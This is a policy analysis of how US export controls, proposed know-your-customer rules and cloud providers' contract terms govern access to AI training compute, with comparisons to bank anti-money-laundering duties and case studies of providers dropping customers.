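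An American cloud company needs a licence to rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia to a developer in Beijing, but apparently not to rent the same developer 1,000 chips in Virginia. The restrictions on US persons still apply in Virginia, but only if the company knows about a weapons or military-intelligence use. American sites may be less of a concern because US investigators can visit them and courts can order the operator to hand over its records, but the developer could still train the same model there.

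If a company runs 500 chips in Malaysia and 500 in Virginia as a single network for a Chinese customer, the Virginia chips might count towards the threshold for the Malaysian site. The phrase "wherever located" would support that reading, and a company in this position would be wise to ask BIS.

### What the provider has to answer for

Section 744.24 makes a provider responsible for knowing who its customer is and how much computing power the customer gets. The provider's billing records already show the amount. The customer's identity is harder to establish, since the customer may use a shell company, but a business renting 760 chips for months will normally have to sign a contract.

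The requirement has almost nothing to do with the model. A covered customer triggers it with the same amount of hardware whether it is training a model to plan cyberattacks or to translate novels. The developer's tests and its decision to publish the weights don't matter either. A provider that needs a licence complies with section 744.24 if it gets one and follows its conditions, and breaks the law if it doesn't get one, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

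The dedicated cluster of 30,000 chips is about 40 times the threshold. If it is outside the United States and the developer's parent company is in China, the provider needs a licence. If the developer is French, this section doesn't apply, even if its testing is careless. The provider's stake in the developer makes no difference by itself, because the test is who controls the developer.

The short rental amounts to about 1% of the threshold, so the provider wouldn't need a licence for it alone, even with a customer in China. The rule doesn't help the people in the images.

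The definition doesn't seem to depend on payment, so a foreign supercomputing centre that gave a Chinese laboratory 1,000 chips as a research grant might need a licence. But if the centre supports a Canadian group that then publishes its model's weights, a Chinese company can download them. The rule limits how much computing power that company can rent, but not its use of models that others trained with far more.

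The recommender exemption is the only point where a provider has to know what the customer is doing, and this will be difficult to establish. The classifiers researchers have tested can separate training from inference, but nobody has shown that they can separate a recommender system from a language model. A social media company may well train both, and could switch its chips between them overnight. The provider will probably rely on a promise in the contract and ask questions if the customer's workload changes.

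### The government's case, and doubts about the rule

The government mainly argues that renting a chip can be as good as owning it. A Chinese company already needed a licence to buy these chips, so BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS says that models trained with the chips could help to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation.

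This is persuasive for a customer that rents a whole cluster for several years, because the customer can do nearly everything an owner could. But the provider can suspend a renter's account, which is easier than reversing a sale. A government that trusted foreign providers to do this might prefer Chinese companies to rent chips in Malaysia than to own them in China.

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's premises with the Singaporean police the following month. In November 2026 the criminal investigation was still open, and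 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Establishing who used a company's chips remotely could take even longer than the two years spent investigating where these chips are.

The threat to cut off future supplies should work against a cloud company that wants to expand, because it will need new chips, but it is weaker against an operator that already has enough. The government also says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

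The drafting has also raised doubts. According to a press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered the rule and wrote it themselves. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule may still be sound, but BIS will have to interpret it for thousands of companies. It took effect before those companies could comment on the threshold or on how to add up linked sites.

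The most difficult legal question concerns data centres that already serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The government can point to BIS's November 2023 requirement for a licence to send advanced chips to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country, even if the chips go somewhere else. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026). If someone built a data centre in Malaysia entirely for one Chinese company, the government could argue that the chips had always been for that company.

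Operators have a good reply, because they own the chips and BIS told the industry in 2009 that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to the regulations and that providers didn't need to ask about nationality. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that before November 2026 export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to customers in places where sending the chips would have needed a licence. It adds that the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

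Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that the May 2026 guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had until further notice, but that BIS pointed companies to its procedure for disclosing their own violations. The 90-day deadline now puts more pressure on operators. Applying for a licence may look like conceding that they need one, but refusing to apply may leave them unable to buy more chips. It is also unclear what an operator would be violating if it lawfully bought its chips years ago and hasn't changed customers since, because continuing the same service is hard to describe as an export or a transfer. This may be why the rule threatens future restrictions instead of an immediate fine.

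### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access itself, so the agency wouldn't have to rely on the movement of chips. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and then stalled in the Senate. In March the bill was waiting for the Senate's banking committee, and as of mid-November it had passed only the House.

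According to Latham & Watkins, the bill covers a foreign person's access over a network to an item under US jurisdiction, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Chips in Virginia are under US jurisdiction, so BIS could use this power to close the gap in section 744.24. BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses need a licence, because the bill itself sets no rules for providers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that implementing the bill would require more customer checks.

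The Senate version also mentions training models that can help people acquire weapons of mass destruction or that can carry out offensive cyber operations. Rules based on those capabilities would be much harder for a provider to follow than rules based on chip counts. The same would be true of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer identification.

A data centre operator accused of serving Chinese customers unlawfully before November 2026 would surely quote Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version of the bill. He said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign customers train models on American chips remotely. His statement may help the operator, but a court wouldn't have to accept a senator's reading of the law, and section 744.24 formally regulates the supply of chips, not access to them.

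A second bill, on cloud security, would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign entities were using data centres in the United States to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, announced it in June 2026 with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer. The bill did not yet have a title or number, so it was much further from becoming law than the Remote Access Security Act.

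## What would know-your-customer duties require, and do they work?

Export controls require some data centre operators to ask where a large customer's parent company has its headquarters. Under a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, a provider would also have to ask what the customer plans to do, and check later whether its behaviour fits the plan. Banks have had such duties for decades, and most proposals for compute borrow from the banking rules.

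### What a bank has to do

Suppose a company that owns five car washes wants to open an account at an American bank. The bank must collect details such as the company's name, address and tax number and check them against documents or databases. It must then identify the beneficial owners, the people who own or control the company, who include anyone holding at least 25% of it. Without this second step, a drug trafficker could open the account through a company with a respectable name.

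Next, the bank rates the risk. Car washes take a lot of cash, which makes them useful for laundering money, so the bank may ask about the company's expected takings and investigate its owners more closely. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. If the company said it would deposit about $20,000 a week and starts depositing $200,000, the bank's software should alert an employee.

If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank must file a suspicious activity report, usually within 30 days, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. It must not tell the customer, and the customer can't sue it over the report. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000, even if they aren't suspicious. It keeps most of its records for five years so investigators can trace the money later.

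The law punishes a bank for failing to take these steps, not for its customer's crime, so a bank that skips them has broken the law even if all its customers are honest. A bank that checks carefully but is fooled by a good forgery has normally done nothing illegal. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle US charges after drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it. Prosecutors charged it with failing to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme and with breaking sanctions, but not with money laundering or drug trafficking.

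Under the same approach, a provider that had properly checked the customer in the short rental would owe nothing for the intimate images.

### A scheme for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed know-your-customer duties only for customers whose total computation reached a high threshold. It suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, a threshold that would have covered only a handful of models at the time.

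The provider would collect proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, and the nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner. It would ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it. It would then check the answers against government registries and sanctions lists.

The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report customers who matched them. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, board members with strong ties to a country of concern, and an order for much more computing power than today's leading models need. Unlike with a bank's suspicious activity report, the government would decide in advance what counts as a reason to report.

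A customer might reach the threshold gradually, so providers would keep a running total of each customer's use and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The government could also order a provider to stop serving a customer that violated the scheme.

Egan and Heim expected few customers to come close to the threshold without passing it, because developers of the largest models use so much more computation than anyone else. That was reasonable in 2023, but Anthropic's training figures for 2026 now make it doubtful.

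### Four roles for a provider

A year later, Heim and colleagues proposed KYC as part of a broader scheme in which compute providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

A securer protects the customer's model and data from theft. Many providers already do this well enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but not persistent, well-funded experts. A record keeper stores information about customers and their usage. A verifier checks whether customers are who they claim to be and whether their work matches their description of it. An enforcer limits or cuts off customers that break the rules.

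Heim and colleagues consider record keeping and closing accounts highly feasible, and think providers could probably verify the identity of large customers. They also want to separate verification from enforcement. The government may have intelligence about a customer that the provider lacks, and some violations a provider discovers may deserve a milder response than cutting the customer off.

One suggestion avoids much of the difficulty of inspecting a model. If the law required developers to notify the government before a large training run, the provider could ask for proof of the notification before supplying the chips. Its staff would only have to check a document, which they are much better placed to do than to judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The developer would remain responsible for the notification's contents.

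### The 2024 proposal

The US government came close to imposing KYC duties on cloud companies through two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to others. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American IaaS providers verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a proposed requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

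In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that combined both sets of duties. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains the reasoning, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text.

Every American IaaS provider would need a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the names of any beneficial owners. It would also log the IP addresses the customer connected from. It would have to verify the customer's identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

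The provider would have to set out in its programme what happens if verification fails. It could refuse the account, restrict it during further checks, or close it. American providers would also have to make their foreign resellers run similar programmes, and to drop a reseller within 30 days if they knew it hadn't fixed its failings.

The second part of the proposal would require providers to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer's transaction that they knew could lead to the training of a large model whose "potential capabilities" could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's details, the estimated number of training operations, the expected start and end dates of training, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the weights from theft. The department would later publish the technical conditions for such a model.

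The proposal covered free services as well as paid ones. In one of its examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model. The company would have to report the transaction. The provider in the dedicated cluster case might also have to report if its developer were foreign. A cloud company's research credits could be covered too, but a donor would not have to report credits given to an American group for the same model.

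The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a 100-day rental of 30,000 chips, twice the value would be about $288 million. A wilful violation could lead to 20 years in prison.

### Objections to the proposal

The duties applied to foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, argued that its members would have to collect information from all their American customers too. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, pointed out that a driving licence wouldn't prove a customer isn't foreign, because foreigners living in the United States can get one. It argued that providers would end up asking for passports, green cards and possibly birth certificates.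 Copies of these would attract hackers and could endanger journalists and dissidents.

CDT asked the department to make providers destroy such documents promptly after confirming that a customer was American. This would protect privacy, but it could harm the people in the short rental's images. If the customer was American and the provider kept no other verified record of his name, the police might have little more than a card number to identify him with.

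The cost estimates were also disputed. BIS put the total at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be much use, partly because it didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. It allowed 20 minutes and, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, $39 for each identity check. The coalition contrasted this with a 2022 Fenergo survey of banks, in which a single KYC review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

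Fenergo sells software for these reviews and may overstate their cost, and a bank's corporate client is usually more complicated than a person renting eight chips. A basic check therefore probably costs closer to $39, or about 2.5% of the revenue from the short rental. A $4,500 review would cost nearly three times that revenue, but would be a trivial expense for the dedicated cluster.

The coalition also said that providers cannot know when customers are training an AI model. That claim is too strong for large training runs, though providers still can't tell what a model will be able to do. The coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on a customer's own certification. A dishonest customer would sign anyway, but the false statement could help prosecutors later, and the provider could show that it had asked.

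CDT's main legal objection was to the reports on training. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Many IaaS providers fit that description, so the proposal would have required them to make disclosures the Act prohibits. Even if the Constitution allows the government to collect such records, a department can't override a statute by regulation. Congress could resolve the conflict by amending the Act.

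### Would it have stopped anyone?

A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded in 2023 that identity checks of this kind would be unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, doubted that the rule would stop groups like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who hid in networks by using valid accounts. It also warned that the rule could divert money from measures that would stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology predicted that bad actors would use Americans as front men or invent American identities, and thought the checks would be a "mere inconvenience" to a sophisticated state.

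These arguments are good ones about hacking, for which an attacker may need only a cheap server for a few days, but they are weaker for a large training run. A customer who wants 30,000 chips for three months has to negotiate a contract, pay more than $140 million and keep up the deception throughout. A state could do this through a front company, but that would leave many more traces than using a stolen credit card. The short rental is much more like the hacking cases, and a customer who knows he is doing something illegal has good reason to use someone else's name.

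IST preferred an alternative already in the proposal. The department could exempt a provider with a good programme for detecting abuse from the identification rules, though not from reporting training runs. The provider would look for red flags such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and could join a consortium to share warnings with competitors. IST's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* argues that checking identity at enrolment costs a lot for the risk it removes, and that providers should manage risk throughout an account's life. Banks do both, and there seems to be no reason for large cloud providers to do only one.

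### What survived

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the mandate for the training reports. Executive Order 13984, which Trump himself had issued, still called for identity checks. AGORA listed the whole rule as proposed but not enacted in a copy collected that March. The cloud security bill that John Moolenaar announced in June 2026 suggests that no general duty of this kind was yet in force.

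California's SB 1047 avoided the problem of sorting foreigners from Americans by covering customers of any nationality. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Most of the bill was about developers, but it also put duties on operators of large computing clusters when a customer used enough computing power to train a model that required more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training promptly.

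The bill defined a computing cluster as one that could in theory do at least 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. If the dedicated cluster used H100s, it would fall well short of that threshold, even though it is big enough for a 10^26 FLOP run. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for the clusters that owners had to report, and Heim and colleagues noted that it would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models.

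California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the duties on clusters. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, also puts its duties on developers. The nearest federal equivalent to KYC for compute is the due diligence BIS has expected of data centres since November 2026, which mainly concerns Chinese and other restricted customers.

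### One customer, step by step

Suppose the 2024 proposal had become law, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A Canadian company asks an American cloud provider for 4,000 H100s for 100 days to run a customer-service model it has already trained. On day 40, it asks for 30,000 chips.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | The company asks for an account | Before the account opens | The provider, on whether it believes the company's account of who it is |
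| Review of the new order | The company wants 7.5 times as many chips | None in the proposal | The provider, on what to ask and whether to sell |
| Report | The provider learns that the company will train a model above the threshold | 15 days | The department sets the technical conditions, and the provider judges whether the model meets them |
| Suspension by the provider | The provider can no longer verify who owns the company | Set by the provider's own programme | The provider |
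| Suspension by the government | A finding of malicious cyber activity | No earlier than 180 days after the finding | The Secretary of Commerce |

At onboarding, the provider finds that a holding company owns 30% of the customer. This is above the 25% threshold, so the provider asks who owns the holding company, gets a name and opens the account. At the usual 40% utilisation, the original order would use about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider has nothing to report.

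The new order doesn't fit the stated purpose, because a customer-service model rarely needs 7.5 times as many chips suddenly. The provider asks why, and the company says it now wants to train a general-purpose model. The provider learns about the training run on day 40 and has to report it by day 55. If the company had said only that business was good, the provider might not have known about the run until its monitoring showed that the chips were training a model.

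If the extra chips start work on day 40, the company's total will reach 50% of the threshold on about day 83, 80% on day 112 and 100% on day 131. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the first two dates would be reminders to finish any outstanding checks. But the total may overstate the size of the model, because Egan and Heim estimate that repeatedly refining a model may bring a developer's total computation to two to four times what the final training run takes.

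Suppose that on day 60 a newspaper reports that the man behind the holding company is a front for somebody else, and the company refuses to explain. The provider can restrict or close the account under its own programme without government approval. It should probably begin by limiting the number of chips, since the story may be wrong. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the unexplained funding could also make the company high-risk, and the government could order a pause if it found a violation.

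The government would learn of the run from the report while it was still going on, but would have no practical way to stop it under the 2024 proposal. The Secretary would first have to find that the company had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, and a newspaper story about its owner wouldn't establish that. Even if the Secretary made that finding on day 60, the provider wouldn't have to act until day 240, more than 100 days after the company passed the threshold.

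### Do the duties work for banks?

The costs are large, but estimates differ greatly. Egan and Heim cite estimates from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, of $40.7 billion for American financial institutions in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 11 American banks. It reported in 2020 that each bank's direct costs for 2018 were between about $14,000 and $21 million. These came to about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks, but less than 1% at the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to estimate a national total, but the burden does seem proportionally heavier for small banks.

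According to FinCEN, banks and other businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year. The 2024 federal budget provided for 350 FinCEN staff, according to Egan and Heim. That is about 13,000 suspicious activity reports per employee, although the police and other agencies also search these reports.

The share of reports that are useful is harder to establish. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. A median of 4% of the reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. The banks have an interest in showing that much of this work is wasted, and the figure misses investigators who read a report without contacting the bank. In a GAO survey of six federal law enforcement agencies,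 more than 72% of staff said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most investigators could use the database even if most reports in it went unread.

The results look worst if the aim is to take money from criminals. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze probably about 0.2% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system. Pol (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, estimated that the policy reduced criminal finances by less than 0.1% and that compliance cost more than a hundred times the sums recovered. Both estimates depend on guesses about the total amount of criminal money, which nobody can observe directly. They also leave out crimes that the checks deterred and convictions that used bank records as evidence. These benefits would have to be very large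 to justify the cost, and nobody has measured them well.

Banks also close the accounts of lawful customers, which they call de-risking. In 2018 the GAO estimated that 80% of banks near the border with Mexico had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk, though its survey couldn't show how many of those customers were lawful. The Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profits, found in 2017 that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banking, most often delayed transfers. A bank earns little from a small charity, so this is the kind of overdeterrence Hamdani warned about.

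### What carries over to compute

Regulators could probably avoid a flood of reports about large training runs. BIS said in 2024 that four large providers dominated the IaaS market, and few customers can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. BIS expected to review about 500 notifications a year under the proposal, with two officials each spending ten hours on every notification. FinCEN could not give that much attention to 4.6 million reports.

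A reporting duty works only if its trigger is clear. CDT observed that almost any large model has "potential" capabilities that "could" help with a cyberattack, since even a model that only writes text could write a fraudulent email. With a trigger that vague, a provider would report every foreign customer with a sizeable order, much as banks file reports to protect themselves, because it faces a penalty for missing a report but none for filing an unnecessary one. A threshold set at a fixed amount of computation would prevent this, even though computation is a poor measure of danger.

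Penalties also have to be credible. By Egan and Heim's account, American regulators didn't enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. A few large cloud companies would be easier to inspect than thousands of banks, but a regulator may know much less about the technology than the companies do, and could come to rely on them for advice on how to regulate them.

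Bank customers soon learned to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold by splitting their deposits, a practice called structuring, which Congress made a crime. A developer could similarly split its work among several cloud providers. Because there are only a few large providers, comparing their customer lists would be fairly practical. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. They warn that sharing information between competitors could raise antitrust problems, so the government would need to say what it allows.

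De-risking could do more damage in compute than in banking. A charity that loses its account can try many other banks, but a developer that needs 30,000 chips may have only a handful of suppliers. If those suppliers share warnings, one mistaken suspicion could shut the developer out of all of them. A KYC law for compute should therefore give a refused customer a reason and a way to appeal. The 2024 proposal partly did this by requiring redress procedures for customers a provider couldn't verify.

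Investigators also understand money laundering much better than they understand dangerous training, because decades of convictions have taught them what a suspicious account looks like. Nobody has a comparable set of convicted AI developers, so a provider's risk ratings would mostly depend on nationality, ownership and funding. These may help identify a front company, but they are of very little use in spotting a reputable developer that is careless. For the dedicated cluster, the provider could complete every check perfectly and still supply the computing power for a model that causes great harm.

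KYC for banks also has international support. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and lists countries that fail to meet them. Customers from those countries then face extra checks elsewhere. Compute has no such body. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks in the 2024 proposal but wanted BIS to delay the training reports until allies had adopted matching rules. Otherwise, customers who disliked the reports could move to a foreign cloud. The United States could pressure foreign providers by threatening to withhold chips, as it now does in its export controls, but Egan and Heim recommend trying diplomacy first.

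## What conditions do clouds and research-credit donors set themselves?

A provider's contract usually lets it refuse or drop customers, even where no statute requires it to check them. The people a model harms can seldom enforce that contract, because they aren't parties to it.

### What the standard terms forbid

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, forbids six kinds of use in a policy it last updated in July 2021. They include illegal activity, violating the rights of others, and spam. The policy doesn't mention AI, but it covers what a customer does during a short rental of its computers.

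Google Cloud bans non-consensual explicit imagery and intellectual property infringement by name. Its policy also applies to customers' use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Its only explicit rule on weapons is in the part about its maps service, and covers only uses likely to break the law.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* of CoreWeave, a specialised AI cloud, bans spreading sexual images without the consent of the people in them. This ban applies to images rather than to the models that make them, but the policy also bans any unlawful purpose and lets CoreWeave act against uses the policy doesn't describe. Customers need written permission to mine cryptocurrency, but not to train a model.

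None of these policies requires a developer to test a model before releasing it. In the dedicated cluster case, a developer that skipped every safety test would probably not have broken any of them.

### Looking, and cutting off

Under its customer agreement of June 2026, AWS may suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. But AWS promises not to look at customers' content, so it will often have to judge their use without that evidence.

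CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* let it read any information it reasonably believes it needs to investigate a violation or protect the public. Its policy describes this as a right, not an obligation, which makes it harder for a victim to argue that CoreWeave had promised to investigate.

Google gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation before suspending them, according to *Google Cloud Terms*, a machine-generated summary from ConductAtlas. That would be a quarter of the short, four-day rental. In October 2024, Google Cloud added a section on generative AI safety and abuse to its suspension terms.

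A grace period can protect customers from wrongful suspension, which some say they have experienced, though it may also seem generous to wrongdoers. Hale (2026) reports in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* that Railway, a company that hosts other businesses' software, blamed a major outage on Google "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status". Suspending one customer can therefore cut off many other businesses that did nothing wrong.

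### Who pays if somebody sues?

Under the standard terms, the customer bears most of the cost of claims over a model through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. AWS customers must cover claims about their use of the service and pay for the time AWS staff spend answering related subpoenas. CoreWeave customers must cover claims arising from their use of the service and from their data.

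If the people in the images from the short rental sued the provider, the indemnity would require the customer to cover the cost of the lawsuit. But he may be untraceable or have no money. An indemnity protects the provider most when the customer is a solvent developer that the victims could probably have sued directly.

AWS handles intellectual property claims separately. It covers claims that its services infringe, and the customer covers claims that the customer's content infringes. Neither has to cover infringement that arises from combining the services or content with something else. A developer sued for training on pirated books might argue that the infringement arose from combining the books with AWS's services, so it owes AWS nothing under this clause. AWS could reply that the pirated books already infringed before they were used for training.

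Google offers an AI indemnity that covers its use of training data and the output of its models. Google Cloud's list of covered services includes Google's own models, such as Gemini and Veo, but not models that customers train themselves. This makes sense, since Google knows what data it used to train Gemini but not what data customers used to train their models.

### What a large customer can negotiate

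The largest developers don't accept standard terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, takes away most of CoreWeave's power to intervene. CoreWeave can suspend service to OpenAI to comply with a court order or a regulator's binding demand, for non-payment, for agreed maintenance, or because of events outside its control. If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or violates the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, and it "shall not have the right to terminate" for that reason. If law enforcement orders a suspension, CoreWeave must cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging the order.

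CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also limits what CoreWeave can learn. Under its standard terms, CoreWeave has no obligation to assess customers' data for specific legal requirements, but under the OpenAI contract it has "no obligation (or right)" to do so. It may collect statistics on its own performance, such as uptime and capacity utilisation, but not statistics that would reveal OpenAI's confidential information. Running a classifier on chip telemetry to infer what OpenAI was training might well breach that clause.

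CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is closer to the usual terms. CoreWeave can monitor Meta's use of the service and can terminate for a material breach that Meta doesn't fix in time.

| Terms | When the provider can cut the customer off | Who covers claims over the customer's model |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard | At once for legal risk; for any reason with 30 days' notice | The customer, with some doubt over combined infringement |
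| Google Cloud, standard | After 24 hours to correct a violation | The customer, for its data and applications |
| CoreWeave, standard | At once, on its good-faith judgement | The customer |
| CoreWeave and Meta | For security or a legal demand; for an uncorrected material breach | Meta, for a list missing from the public copy |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | Not for unlawful use, unless an authority demands it | OpenAI, with no cap for unlawful use |

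OpenAI had a legitimate reason to want these protections. A developer that spends billions on a cluster can't risk losing it because a supplier's employee misreads a policy. The uncapped indemnity also gives OpenAI a strong reason to obey the law, and CoreWeave can still comply with a government order.

Still, the result weakens the hope that providers will police large developers voluntarily. The provider in the short rental has full power to act but almost no information. CoreWeave, which deals with OpenAI over years, has given up much of its power by contract. Doing so may even help it defend against a claim of vicarious copyright infringement. Amazon's contract with Anthropic isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether such terms are common.

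### OctoML drops Civitai

Two well-documented cases in which a provider cut off a customer suggest what makes providers act when their contracts allow it. Civitai runs a website where people share image models and generate pictures with them. In 2023, the company OctoML generated these pictures using AWS servers. Civitai also offered "bounties", which PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) describes as rewards for generating realistic images of real people.

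Internal messages leaked to 404 Media, a technology news site, showed that OctoML had thought some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography" before the public knew of the problem, but decided to keep working with Civitai. 404 Media published its investigation on 5 December. OctoML at first indicated that it would continue with new safeguards, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. It introduced a filter that blocked even the prompt "woman nude", but ended the relationship within days.

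Civitai also introduced its own measures, including one meant to prevent sexual images of children. But 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that Civitai's block on sexual images of celebrities worked for only some names. By the Saturday after the investigation, Civitai was telling users that it had found a potential new provider and that explicit images might return the next day.

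OctoML could see the prompts and filter the images because it was running finished models. A provider that only supplied chips for training would have had neither option.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. That August, the Guardian and two other outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast quantities of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, 2025). Microsoft (2025) then hired a law firm to investigate and said that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

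On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report without accessing customer content, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). It relied on its own business records, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Storage records reveal little by themselves, but these became useful after journalists explained what the storage might contain.

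Microsoft disabled some services used by an Israeli military unit but said it would continue its other work with Israel, according to BBC's *Microsoft cuts off some services used by Israeli military unit*. GeekWire reports that this work included cybersecurity. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon Web Services, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon and the Israeli military didn't respond to the Guardian's questions.

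In both cases the provider acted after journalists exposed the customer, and the customer seems to have been able to switch to another provider. Two cases are very weak evidence about providers in general, particularly because customers dropped quietly don't make the news, and neither case concerned training. But OctoML's decision to keep serving the customer despite its employees' concerns is a reason not to assume that a provider will act on what it knows.

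### The rules for donated compute

Donors of research credits can be more selective than clouds, because they usually have too few chips for all their applicants. Google's TPU Research Cloud gives researchers free use of TPUs, AI chips that Google designs. Applicants fill in a short form, and Google expects those it accepts to share their work through papers, open-source code, blog posts or other means, to give feedback on the chips, and to follow its AI principles. In February 2025 Google removed from those principles a pledge not to develop weapons or certain surveillance technology, which shows that it can change a condition on grantees without changing the programme itself.

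The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, asks researchers for a short proposal. Its main track is for open research, and a separate track handles sensitive data such as medical records. The task force that designed NAIRR recommended in 2023 that it vet projects for risks to privacy and civil rights, with advice from an ethics board.

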